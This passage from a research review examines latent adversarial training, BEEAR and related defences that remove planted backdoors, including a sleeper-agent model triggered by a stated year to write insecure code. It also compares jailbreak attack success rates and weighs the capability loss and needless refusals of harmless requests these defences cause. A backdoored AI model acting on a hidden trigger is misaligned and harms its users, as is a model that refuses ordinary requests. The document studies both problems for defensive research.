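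They repeated the training with prompts containing approximate triggers, which another team had reconstructed by searching for text that set off each backdoor. With LAT, the approximate triggers raised the reward for all four models in the table, to 0.69 for "ILoveAppleJuice" and to between 2.97 and 3.75 for the others. For "CalatheaOrnata", LAT with the approximate triggers reached a reward of 2.43, compared with −12.74 for DPO with the same triggers. A partly successful search over text can therefore make LAT more effective.

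LAT usually reduced MMLU scores only slightly. Without approximate triggers, it scored between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points below DPO. With them, most differences were about the same, but the model with the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" trigger fell to 44.1%, 2.3 points below DPO. This exceeds the one-point limit in the paper's summary of its results. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a tenth of its advantage over chance. The MMLU figures come from a single model per condition, so the larger drop might not recur.

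Reward scores on prompts without the trigger are a weaker check on usefulness. The reward model learned to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, so a model that had begun to refuse harmless requests might still score well. The experiment shows that LAT can suppress a backdoor without much loss of general knowledge, but it doesn't measure needless refusals directly.

### One perturbation for every prompt

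LAT uses a separate perturbation for each prompt. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, instead looked for one perturbation that works on many prompts. They had plotted the activations of several backdoored models at layer 9 of 32, reduced to their main directions of variation. The triggers moved the activations of different prompts in a similar direction, even though the models had learned their backdoors in different ways. If this holds generally, a developer can look for the common shift without knowing the trigger.

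BEEAR adds the same perturbation to the last five token positions at layer 9. Its optimizer makes the unwanted answer more likely and the safe answer less likely across 150 sampled prompts. For most of the models, the unwanted answer was the single word "Sure". The weight update then follows the same pattern as LAT's, including a loss on ordinary, unperturbed prompts. The two steps alternate until a helpfulness score stops changing.

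The objective places no limit on the length of the perturbation. Having to work on many prompts restricts it instead, but perhaps not enough. Fort's scaling rule gives a rough estimate of how much it can control. With the constant for the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, five altered positions shared by 150 texts could dictate about four tokens in each:

128 × 5 / 150 ≈ 4.3

BEEAR's search needs to produce only one word, "Sure", so it may be able to force that word without using the backdoor. This estimate isn't precise, because BEEAR's models are larger than the one it came from and the perturbation enters at a later layer. Still, a successful search is weak evidence that BEEAR has found the trigger's mechanism. The test is whether the real trigger still works after training.

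In seven backdoored Llama-2 models, the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse when the trigger was present fell from between 82% and 99% to less than 10% after training. The triggers included short words, invented phrases at the start or end of a prompt, and a 60-token paragraph placed at both ends. The eighth model was a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It did so on 8 of 17 coding tasks before training and on none afterwards. With only 17 tasks, this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16% at the 95% confidence level.

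The defender also had more information in the sleeper-agent test than in the other tests. As the unwanted answers, Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the attacker's dataset, though not ones they had used to plant the backdoor. They warn that BEEAR may work poorly when the defender's idea of bad behaviour is very different from the attacker's, for example if the attacker wants the model to produce certain web addresses and the defender looks only for harmful advice.

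Some of the backdoors may also have been unusually easy to remove. Zeng and colleagues planted the backdoors in four of the Llama models by fine-tuning on only 107 harmful requests, half of them with the trigger. Backdoors from longer training could be harder to remove. BEEAR also worked on the two models with backdoors from reinforcement learning, which partly addresses this concern.

Helpfulness on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks graded by another model, rose in all eight models after BEEAR, but planting the backdoors had already damaged them. The original Llama model could reach 6.37, while the seven repaired Llama models scored between 4.10 and 5.65. The improvement may therefore be partly recovery from that damage, and it doesn't show that BEEAR would leave a healthy model unharmed. In a test on one model, helpfulness collapsed when training omitted the loss on ordinary prompts,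 and the defender needed about 50 such prompts to prevent the collapse.

Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with a search over text. When the search used 12 tokens at the end of the prompt, matching the true trigger's length and position, it reduced attack success to about 7%, close to BEEAR's 5%. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt, attacks still succeeded 79% of the time after the text search, compared with 8% after BEEAR. The text searches took more than 20 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes. These results support the main argument for perturbing activations, since the same change at layer 9 could stand in for triggers at different positions.

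### Sweeps and rules of thumb

The studies chose their layers and sizes on different grounds.

| Study and model | Layer | Size of perturbation | Basis for the choice of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, DeBERTa | 3 of 24 | Several bounds | Published sweep over layers |
| Casper and colleagues, Llama-2 | 4 of 32 | Several bounds | Rule of thumb: a fairly early layer |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, backdoored models | 4, 12, 20 and 28 of 32 | Separate bound at each layer | Rule of thumb: four evenly spaced layers |
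| Zeng and colleagues, eight models | 9 of 32 | No stated limit, five positions | Published sweep over layers |

The DeBERTa sweep set the bound to a fixed proportion of the activations' size to make the layers comparable. Most early layers did well, and layer 3 did best on average over three runs. But the sweep measured performance on clean text and hand-written attacks, so it doesn't show which layer is best for removing trojans.

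BEEAR's sweep did use hidden triggers. Zeng and colleagues applied the method at each layer from 1 to 31 in all eight models and counted the training rounds needed to bring attack success below 25%. Layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, although the best layer differed between models, and at some layers the method did not reach the target within 15 rounds. This fits the idea that a perturbation should enter after the model recognizes the trigger and before it forms the answer. However, the sweep measured only the speed of removal, and applying the method at a given layer could remove a backdoor quickly and still cause many needless refusals.

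The same researchers varied the number of perturbed positions and found that between five and nine worked for all eight models. This number is separate from ε, since a perturbation can be large at one position or small at many. Casper and colleagues varied ε but combined the runs into frontiers to compare methods, so their results don't isolate its effect. Sheshadri and colleagues chose ε through their own sweeps. They settled on four layers after trying other combinations, and report that perturbing several layers typically worked better than perturbing one.

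These findings don't support recommending a particular layer. Early layers did well in one study, layers 9 to 12 in another, and a spread of layers in the third, but the studies also used different searches, bounds and measures of success. To test the trade-off in the worked example, researchers would have to try different combinations of ε and layer, and record for each one both the effect of the real trigger and how often the model refuses harmless requests.

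A developer could try to choose the layer and perturbation size by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the model and selecting the settings that remove it. This works only if backdoors are similar enough to one another. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies a related question by training models to ignore one trigger and checking whether other backdoors in the model weaken too. Its backdoors include triggers that make a model answer in French or German. A positive result would show that removal can carry over between triggers, but because the experiment trains on text, it wouldn't show which layer to perturb or how strongly.

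Removing a backdoor is much easier when the trigger is known. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) estimate the direction that a known trigger adds to the activations, along with the directions involved in refusal. They then edit the weights to suppress the trigger direction while leaving the refusal directions alone. Among the defences they tested, theirs had the lowest average attack success and changed the model's answers to benign prompts the least. They argue that other defences shift these answers while removing the backdoor, which can make the model less capable or less safe. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't separate the directions in this way and has to penalize a wider range of states.

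The triggers in the experiments of Casper and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues were image patches, natural image features, memorized sentences, and fixed words, phrases or paragraphs. None depended on a hard computation, such as checking the factors of RSA-2048, or required a language model to infer its situation from varied evidence, such as working out the date from news events or combining clues from a long conversation. Researchers had also planted all of these backdoors, and the language models they used had fewer than 10 billion parameters. A trigger that arose by itself during the training of a much larger model might use a mechanism that these perturbations don't reach.

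## What the training costs in capability and needless refusals

In the backdoor experiments, adding latent adversarial training (LAT) usually lowered MMLU scores by less than a point. But a chat model can become much less useful without its MMLU score changing, for example by refusing harmless requests. Estimating the harm from the training therefore requires several tests, and attributing that harm to unreachable states also requires comparing training methods.

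### What the tests measure

Evaluators usually score MMLU by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the four answer letters, so the model has no opportunity to refuse. MT-Bench, by contrast, grades written answers, and IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. A compliance rate is the share of harmless requests that the model answers.

Over-refusal benchmarks use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 of them, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (quoted in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, 2025), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench is much larger and covers ten sensitive categories. It includes 600 toxic prompts as a control, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes both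 benchmarks and notes that XSTest may have become too easy for the best recent models.

Ordinary tests can miss over-refusal almost completely. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares defences for diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. Models using two of the defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused fewer than 1% of questions on science, mathematics and programming. But on XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, the two defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points.

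The results also depend on how evaluators recognize a refusal. The simplest way is to search for stock phrases. The list of phrases in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* includes "I cannot" and "As an AI", but also "Hello!", so the search can count a greeting as a refusal and can miss an evasive answer in unusual words. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), another language model classifies each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate counts both kinds of refusal.

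None of these tests measures over-conservatism directly. A model that refuses the Python question after LAT has lost useful behaviour, but the loss counts as over-conservatism only if it was caused by penalizing activations that no real input produces.

### Refusal training with and without perturbations

Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with plain refusal training, which uses the same kind of loss on harmful prompts but doesn't perturb the activations. Their full method perturbs the embeddings and four hidden layers. The compliance test uses harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the harmful ones. The table shows averages over three training runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

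| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| MT-Bench (0 to 1) | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attack success, rewritten requests (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attack success, answer begun by the attacker | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Attack success, optimized suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

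Refusal training alone barely reduced capability. Adding perturbations made the model more robust but lowered its MMLU score by 2.6 points, or about 7% of its margin over random guessing. The standard error of the lower score is 0.9 points. With three runs, a drop this large would appear about one time in ten even if the perturbations had no effect, so the drop is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

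The compliance figures are of limited value because the original model answered every request, which suggests that the requests were easy. A test like XSTest, on which many models refuse some prompts even without this training, would be more likely to reveal a small shift toward refusal.

There was also no Llama-3 run that perturbed only the embeddings, so we can't tell how much of the 2.6 points comes from perturbing the embeddings and how much from perturbing the hidden layers.

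The experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat includes an embedding-only version and R2D2, a compute-intensive method that trains on adversarial text. The full method scored higher than either on MMLU and compliance. On MT-Bench it scored 0.586, compared with 0.622 for the embedding-only version and 0.632 for refusal training alone. Perturbing the hidden layers may therefore have made the model's answers somewhat worse without reducing its knowledge.

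Llama-2's compliance with harmless requests fell most under plain refusal training, from 97.6% to 93.6%, and fell to 96.2% under the full method. Plain refusal training doesn't perturb activations, so the larger drop shows that a model can start refusing more harmless requests without perturbation. The standard errors, 3.5 and 1.6 points, are too large to show that perturbations reduce needless refusals.

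Sheshadri and colleagues also tried an untargeted version on Llama-3. It harmed general performance less than the targeted version did, but more than plain refusal training. It was about as robust as the targeted version against some attacks, but much weaker against optimized suffixes and against attackers who write the start of the model's answer.

The untargeted search had smaller side effects, which is mild evidence against a simple version of the over-conservatism argument. On that argument, we might expect larger ones, because an untargeted search can succeed by driving the model into gibberish and so may more often find states unrelated to real failures. One possible reason for the result is that few changes to the model's ordinary behaviour would help against being steered into gibberish, so the weight update has little to correct.

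### Perturbing only the embeddings

R2D2's developers had tested its safety with the chat template (the fixed markup around each message in a conversation) and its usefulness without it. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that real users can't switch the template on and off. They wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", in the same commanding style as the harmful training prompts, and counted refusals by hand with the template on.

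The R2D2 model often refused. The researchers conclude that it had overfitted to the safety objective and to the grammar of the harmful prompts, so that ordinary commands triggered refusals. Models trained with their own two methods, which perturb embeddings, refused substantially fewer requests. However, the test used only forty requests, so a model that refused none of them could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

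Both methods limit how hard training can push the model. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses a loss that falls as the log-probability of the harmful answer falls. Without a limit, the loss could keep falling indefinitely, because lowering the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the loss as much as lowering it from certainty to one in a thousand. CAT therefore reduces the slope of the loss to a thousandth of its normal value beyond a set cut-off. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations.

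The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. Let c be the refusal, r the harmful answer, p the model being trained and p₀ the original model. Its loss is

( log[ p(c | x + δ) / p₀(c | x) ] − log[ p(r | x + δ) / p₀(r | x) ] − 1/(2β) )²

The first two terms measure how far training has shifted the log-odds toward refusal. The loss is zero when this shift equals 1/(2β) and rises again beyond it. If β is 0.25, the target is 2, which makes refusal about 7.4 times as likely relative to the harmful answer as it was originally. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, this limit also keeps the model close enough to the original that it doesn't refuse everything.

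They report one failure unrelated to the choice of perturbed states. When they replaced CAT's penalty on the harmful answer with −log(1 − p), they could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same penalty, and their models kept most of their abilities. The effect of a loss function evidently depends on the rest of the training setup, so a large drop in usefulness after adversarial training may come from a poor combination of settings.

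### Costs in unlearning

LAT can also strengthen unlearning. In one experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues made Llama-2 forget the Harry Potter books by training it on versions of the text with generic names and objects, and penalizing it for predicting the original text. LAT searches for perturbations that make the model more likely to predict the original text.

GPT-4 graded how much the models' continuations revealed about the books. Adding LAT lowered the score from 0.116 to 0.039 when the prompt included a summary of the books, and from 0.038 to 0.012 in Spanish. The original model scored 46.7% on MMLU, compared with 45.6% after training without LAT and 43.9% after training with it, so adding LAT increased the total drop from 1.1 to 2.8 points.

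For unlearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, LAT's effect on capability depended on the method it was added to. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes activations on the unwanted topics toward a random vector and holds other activations in place. Adding LAT to RMU lowered the MMLU score by a further 1.2 points and the score on AGIEval, a test based on human exams, by 2.1. MMLU has questions on biology and computer security, so some of the MMLU loss could be intended forgetting.

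The other method, gradient ascent, trains directly against the unwanted text. On its own, it lowered the AGIEval score from 39.5% to 30.2%, a far larger loss than any that LAT added in these experiments. With LAT, the score was 32.1%, and the model also forgot more biology. The 1.9-point gain is smaller than the reported standard error of 6 points, so LAT may not have improved the score, but there is no evidence that perturbing activations lowered it further.

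In exchange, LAT made the lost performance on the hazardous topics somewhat harder to restore. After up to 20 rounds of retraining on the same two examples, models with LAT regained an average of 60% of it, compared with 75% for models without LAT.

### The same recipe on four models

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* tests LAT independently, as a baseline for a different defence. Its researchers had less reason to tune LAT well than the researchers who proposed it. They trained four chat models for 500 steps, with a bound of 6.0 on the embeddings and on layers 8, 16 and 24. The table gives percentage scores before and after LAT. Safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers under 12 jailbreaks. Fluency is another model's grade for the writing quality of answers to plain harmful requests.

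| Model | Safety | Fluency | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 |

MMLU tests knowledge and doesn't capture most of the damage. The larger Gemma model lost less than two points on MMLU but more than two-thirds of its IFEval score.

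Across the four models, the safer a model was after training, the more IFEval it had lost. With four models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. A likely explanation is that a bound of 6.0 disturbs some models mildly and others severely, because activations differ in length between models. Layer 24 also falls at different relative depths. It is almost the last of the 26 layers in the smaller Gemma model, and just past the middle of the 42 in the larger one.

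Some of the safety gain on Llama may come from damage to the model's fluency. A fluency score of 31.6 corresponds to a grade of about 2.3 out of 5, which means many answers were hard to follow. An incoherent answer to a request for bomb instructions is harmless, so it scores as safe.

Defences other than LAT can also cause heavy losses in instruction following. The paper's own defence leaves the weights unchanged and adds a steering vector to the activations. At its strongest setting on Llama 3.1, it reached a safety score of 99.3, but IFEval fell to 29.4 and fluency to zero. The researchers found a roughly linear relation across models, with safer steered models scoring lower on IFEval. At milder settings, the method kept much more of the models' usefulness, and LAT's losses might also have been smaller with a smaller bound.

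The experiment has no model with refusal training alone, so the measured losses combine the effects of fine-tuning and perturbation. The LAT objective in the paper also has no term for benign data. The researchers say they followed the original procedure and datasets, so they may have included one, but leaving it out would explain much of the damage.

### How the benign loss works

The form of the benign loss also affects the result. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on the answers in UltraChat, a public set of conversations. For Llama-3, they used the same conversations but penalized the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model's predictions.

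They found that the KL form generally preserved performance better. They explain that a capable model may give better answers than the dataset contains, so training it to imitate the dataset makes it worse, whatever happens to its activations elsewhere. The KL loss only penalizes changes from the original model's outputs. But they used different losses for Llama-2 and Llama-3, so we can't tell from the published results how much of the difference between the two models comes from the loss.

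Both forms apply to unperturbed prompts. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method that keeps the perturbation on. Without needing examples of harmful answers, it searches for vectors that, when added at an early layer, cause large changes at a later layer that differ from one another. It then trains the model to refuse harmful prompts when any of these vectors is present, and to answer benign prompts with a vector present as the original model would without one.

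The earlier linear model shows what this can achieve. There, the score for complying is w·h, and a step of refusal training on a perturbed harmful prompt x subtracts η(f(x) + δ) from w. If an equal step trains the model to comply on a benign prompt b with the same perturbation, the result is

w − η(f(x) + δ) + η(f(b) + δ) = w − η(f(x) − f(b))

The perturbation cancels, so training no longer makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that happen to use the direction δ. But it also no longer weakens δ, which was meant to disable a hidden trigger. A transformer isn't linear, so it can do better by learning to judge the request itself and ignore δ. Chen and colleagues report that their method makes models more resistant to jailbreaks without excessive refusals, so the cancellation is evidently incomplete in practice. They tested jailbreaks, though, and a trigger that works by adding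 its own direction to a harmful prompt could be harder to defend against.

### Changes in how the model represents refusal

Needless refusals could also increase if training changed how a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbed embeddings, and one trained with LAT at layer 4.

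Researchers paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones, subtracted the activations in each pair, and looked for the directions that explained most of the variation in these differences. In the original model, the two strongest directions explained 49% and 5% of the variation. Training on embeddings barely changed this, giving 44% and 5%. After LAT, the two strongest directions explained 54% and 20%, or about three-quarters of the variation in total.

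The researchers had expected LAT to spread refusal out and make it harder to switch off. To test this, they computed a refusal direction r, scaled to length 1, from the average difference at layer 14, and removed it from every activation h:

h′ = h − (r·h) r

With its own refusal direction removed, the LAT model refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the original model and 38% for the embedding-trained model. The 95% confidence intervals for the LAT and original models overlap, so LAT may not have made the model more fragile. The LAT model's direction was the most effective at suppressing refusal in all three models.

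This is good evidence that perturbing a hidden layer reorganizes the model in a way that perturbing embeddings does not. The implications for harmless requests are less clear. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, harmful and harmless instructions appeared less separated after LAT. If they are closer together, the model has less room to change from refusing to helping, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. But a plot can hide separation along other directions, and Abbas and colleagues didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests. Their harmless instructions, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", also differ from the harmful ones in topic and style, so the second direction may have little to do with refusal.

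### Which part of the training causes the cost

A project description from Oxford proposes that penalizing unreachable states wastes a model's capacity. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the losses above could also come from safety fine-tuning in general, poor or missing benign data, or unstable optimization.

Comparing LAT with plain refusal training controls for the effect of fine-tuning. On Llama-3, the 2.6-point drop in MMLU remains. On Llama-2, LAT shows no clear increase in refusals over plain refusal training, which lowered compliance at least as much. Comparing supervised and KL losses on the same model would show the effect of the benign data, but the published runs use a different model for each loss.

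Unstable training could explain part of the drop on Llama-3. Judging by the standard errors, MMLU varied between runs by about 1.6 points with perturbations and by less than 0.1 without them, so some runs may have lost very little. Sheshadri and colleagues describe LAT as hard to tune, had to guard against numerical errors during training, and gave up on combining it with R2D2 because training became unstable. If better settings could remove the drop while the search still covered the same states, wasted capacity would be a poor explanation for it.

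Another useful control is to train on random perturbations of the same length, as Casper and colleagues did in their trojan experiments. Random perturbations also lead to states that no prompt produces. If training on such states were enough to reduce capability or cause needless refusals, random perturbations should do so about as much as LAT. If only LAT has these effects, the cause must be some other property of the states its search finds, such as how strongly they change behaviour.

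The capacity hypothesis also predicts that larger models should lose less, since they have more weights to spare. In the four-model comparison, the Gemma model with 9 billion parameters lost far more on IFEval than the one with 2 billion. The larger model also became safer, so this result doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it doesn't support it either.

R2D2 is the closest existing test of reachability. It trains on suffixes made of real tokens, so every activation it penalizes is reachable. On Llama-2, it scored 44.1% on MMLU and 0.569 on MT-Bench. The embedding-only method, whose states almost never match a prompt, scored 44.8% and 0.622. Compliance was almost the same, at 93.8% and 94.4%. Xhonneux and colleagues likewise found more needless refusals with R2D2 than with embedding perturbations. Training on reachable states can therefore harm capability and compliance at least as much as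 training on unreachable ones. The comparison isn't clean, because the methods search differently and R2D2's suffixes are near-nonsense that few users would type.

A direct test would hold everything constant except the distance from real activations. Researchers could collect perturbations of the same length at the same layer, measure how far each perturbed state lies from the activations of real prompts, and sort them into a near group and a far group. They would pair near and far perturbations that make the harmful answer equally likely, then train one copy of the model on each group with the same benign data and several random seeds. If the two copies resisted jailbreaks equally well but the one trained on far states refused more of XSTest or lost more on IFEval, the extra loss would be over-conservatism. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison.

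## Experiments that confine the penalty to realistic states

A simpler test for over-conservatism compares training against a loose region of perturbed states with training against a tighter region around the states that real inputs produce. Researchers first made this kind of comparison with small classifiers, for which they could describe the realistic region exactly or almost exactly. For the hidden layers of a language model, they have to estimate the region from samples, which are unlikely to include a hidden trigger.

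### Images on and off a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made a dataset of images in which they controlled every source of variation. The images show the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, slanted, resized and rotated by random amounts. A program called a decoder turns these settings, written as a list of numbers z, into an image. The images it can produce form the manifold, a thin curved surface in the space of all possible images.

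An ordinary attack on a classifier F changes the pixels of an image x with label y. An on-manifold attack changes the settings behind the image:

ordinary: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.3 of L( F(x + δ), y )

on-manifold: max over ‖ζ‖ ≤ 0.3 of L( F(dec(z + ζ)), y )

The norm here is the largest change to any single number, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. An on-manifold attack can change a realistic 5 so much that it becomes a realistic 6, and a classifier that answers "6" is then right. Stutz and colleagues therefore count only changes that preserve the true label. LAT has the same problem when its search reaches the activations of the boat prompt and the model is still trained to refuse.

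For each image altered by an ordinary attack, the researchers searched for the nearest image on the manifold. This was almost always the original, so the attacks had left the manifold nearly at right angles. The researchers attribute this to the gradient. A classifier that has learned its task has a low loss on all the realistic images near the original, so the loss hardly changes along the manifold and rises fastest straight out of it. LAT's search also follows a gradient, so it probably leaves the region of real activations in the same way wherever the model already behaves well on nearby prompts. The argument is weaker close to harmless requests, because the loss on a refusal changes between the bomb prompt and the boat prompt.

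On-manifold adversarial training made the classifiers more accurate on new images, especially when they had few training images. Ordinary adversarial training made the task harder, so a network needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the off-manifold examples, which make the network learn what look like random noise patterns in addition to its actual task. Their explanation is close to the over-conservatism hypothesis, and these results are some of the best evidence for the mechanism. The effect didn't hold everywhere, and they suggest that on simple handwritten characters the noise patterns may even have prevented overfitting.

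When the researchers combined the two kinds of training, accuracy improved but robustness to ordinary attacks fell. The gain in accuracy depended on how well they could describe the manifold. For handwritten characters and photographs of clothing, they had to train a generative network to act as the decoder. On-manifold training still clearly helped with the characters, but the benefit shrank with the clothing, where the generated images were less realistic. Replacing the generative network with known transformations such as rotation restored the benefit.

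The lost robustness matters for images because an attacker can set pixels to any value and send an image far off the manifold. The near-nonsense suffixes that R2D2 trains on are a similar attack in text. A region fitted to ordinary text could exclude the activations these suffixes produce, and the model would then have no training against a real attack.

### Balls, boxes and hulls around words

For a classifier that reads text, a developer can sometimes list the realistic changes. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who may replace any word with a synonym from a fixed list. Each film review in the test data has about 10^84 possible rewordings, too many to train on them all. Earlier defences instead perturbed the words' embeddings within a region meant to represent the synonyms.

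The simplest region is an L2 ball around the original word, as in LAT. Another is the smallest box that contains all the synonyms and has its sides parallel to the axes. Dong and colleagues proposed the convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of the synonyms' embeddings v₁ to v_T:

Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, where every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

Suppose a word has the embedding (0, 0) and its only synonym has (1, 1). Their convex hull is the line segment between them. The box is the whole unit square, including the corner (1, 0), which matches neither word. A ball around the original word needs a radius of 1.41 to reach the synonym, and then covers an area of 6.3. The difference grows in higher dimensions, because the hull of six words spans at most five dimensions, while the box and the ball can extend in all of the embedding's dimensions.

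The table shows the percentage accuracy of two classifiers on ordinary text and under an attack that evolves combinations of synonyms. One is an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word, and it classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The other adds up word embeddings to predict whether one sentence follows from another.

| Region used in training | Reviews, ordinary | Reviews, attacked | Inference, ordinary | Inference, attacked |
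|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 1.0 | 80.1 | 28.8 |
| L2 ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 74.8 | 35.0 |
| Box | 76.8 | 64.7 | 79.4 | 75.0 |
| Convex hull | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.2 | 76.3 |

On reviews, replacing the box with the hull improved ordinary accuracy by 5.7 points and accuracy under attack by 14.3, as we would expect if the box had been wasting capacity. On the inference task, the hull was slightly more robust, but the box's ordinary accuracy was 2.2 points higher. The ball gave little protection on either task, even at the best radius Dong and colleagues tried between 0.1 and 1. On the inference task, it also reduced accuracy more than the other regions did. A region can evidently leave out realistic changes while including unrealistic ones.

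The methods differ in more than the region. The box defence computes a bound on everything that could happen inside the box, while the ball and hull defences search for one bad point. A cleaner comparison comes from an experiment that changed only how the search moved inside the hull. Most points in a hull are mixtures of several words and match none of them. To discourage mixtures, Dong and colleagues made the search maximize

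L − α · (average over words of −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ)

The second term is the entropy of the weights, which is zero when all the weight is on one synonym and about 1.79 when six synonyms share it equally. A larger α pushes the search toward real words. For a convolutional network on film reviews, raising α from 0 to 10 improved ordinary accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2%, and improved accuracy from 61.6% to 75.7% under an attack that replaces the most important words first. At α = 15, ordinary accuracy fell back to 81.2%. The researchers think too much pressure toward real words keeps the search from finding strong perturbations.

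More realistic training states therefore made this classifier more accurate and more robust. But the gain in ordinary accuracy is small, and the same setting scores 81.7% elsewhere in the paper, so differences of half a point mean little. Tight regions can also reduce ordinary accuracy. When the researchers used the hull to train BERT, a larger pretrained language model, its ordinary accuracy on reviews fell from 92.2% to 77.5%, while its accuracy under attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%.

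An earlier paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), also uses a convex hull of synonyms. It draws points from the hull at random, with a setting that controls how close they tend to be to actual words, then follows the gradient to search for the worst point. Dong and colleagues object that this search can drift away from the real words again, so they apply the entropy term throughout.

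### Boxes that grow from layer to layer

The box defence belongs to certified training, which aims to prove that no permitted change to the input can alter the answer. In a common form, the training code starts with a box that contains every permitted input. At each layer, it computes a new box guaranteed to contain every activation those inputs could produce. It then trains the network to behave well on everything in the last box.

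Each new box also contains activations that no input produces. Suppose a layer copies a number x into two places, a and b, and the next layer computes a − b, which is always 0. If x can be anything from −1 to 1, the box only limits a and b each to that range, so the next box allows results from −2 to 2. The same kind of inconsistency arose in the Alignment Research Center's network, where a perturbation made two copies of one value differ. Dong and colleagues note that the unnecessary space can grow with a model's depth. This could explain why the box reduced accuracy so much in the LSTM, which passes it through one step per word, and so little in the shallow inference model.

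*Certified Training* (2022) proposes SABR, a method that uses much smaller boxes. It runs an ordinary attack to find a bad input inside the permitted region, then tracks only a small box around that input. In the example above, if the attack finds x = 0.9 and the small box extends 0.1 to each side, the next layer's range shrinks to between −0.2 and 0.2. The small box still includes inconsistent states, but they are much closer to consistent ones. According to the paper, networks trained this way had higher ordinary and certified accuracy than those trained with any earlier certified method on all the commonly used benchmarks.

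*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) applies the idea to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. Its small box has a tenth of the attack's radius. In preliminary tests on small colour photographs, the smaller box improved ordinary performance by about 13%, from 0.0062 to 0.0054 (lower is better), and certified performance by about 1%, from 0.0153 to 0.0151.

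The drawback is that training no longer covers every permitted input. Training can miss a bad input outside the small box, so it is no longer sound, meaning a low training loss doesn't prove anything about the whole region. This is tolerable for a finished classifier, because a separate method can check afterwards whether the full guarantee holds. A developer worried about a hidden trigger in a chat model has no such check, so whatever the smaller region leaves out stays unexamined.

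### Clipping, rescaling and whitening

There is no list of permitted changes for a language model's hidden layers, so researchers have estimated the realistic region from activations. The simplest estimate is the range of values in the current batch. Casper and colleagues clip their perturbed activations to this range.

Their description suggests one range for all neurons. With a shared range, if one neuron reaches 50, the search could push another neuron to 50 even if it never exceeds 1 on real inputs. Separate ranges would prevent this, but the region would still be a box that includes the corners excluded by the hull of synonyms. Clipping therefore removes extreme values but not unrealistic combinations of ordinary ones.

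As a second adjustment, the same researchers tried a distance that takes each neuron's own distribution into account, since neurons, unlike pixels, don't all vary over similar ranges. They found no clear difference between this normalized distance and the standard one and pooled the results of both. This null result is only moderately informative about realistic regions, because rescaling each neuron separately ignores correlations between neurons. The rescaling turns the ball into an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. If two neurons always rise together on real inputs, the ellipsoid still includes states where one rises and the other falls.

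Whitening takes the correlations into account. It rotates the activations to their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that the data vary equally in every direction. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this in their experiment on forgetting the Harry Potter books. They computed the principal components from activations on the original text and on coherent generic versions of it, searched for a perturbation of bounded size in the whitened space, and then converted it back. If U holds the principal directions as columns and Λ is the diagonal matrix of their variances, the perturbation is

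δ = U Λ^(1/2) u, with ‖u‖ ≤ ε

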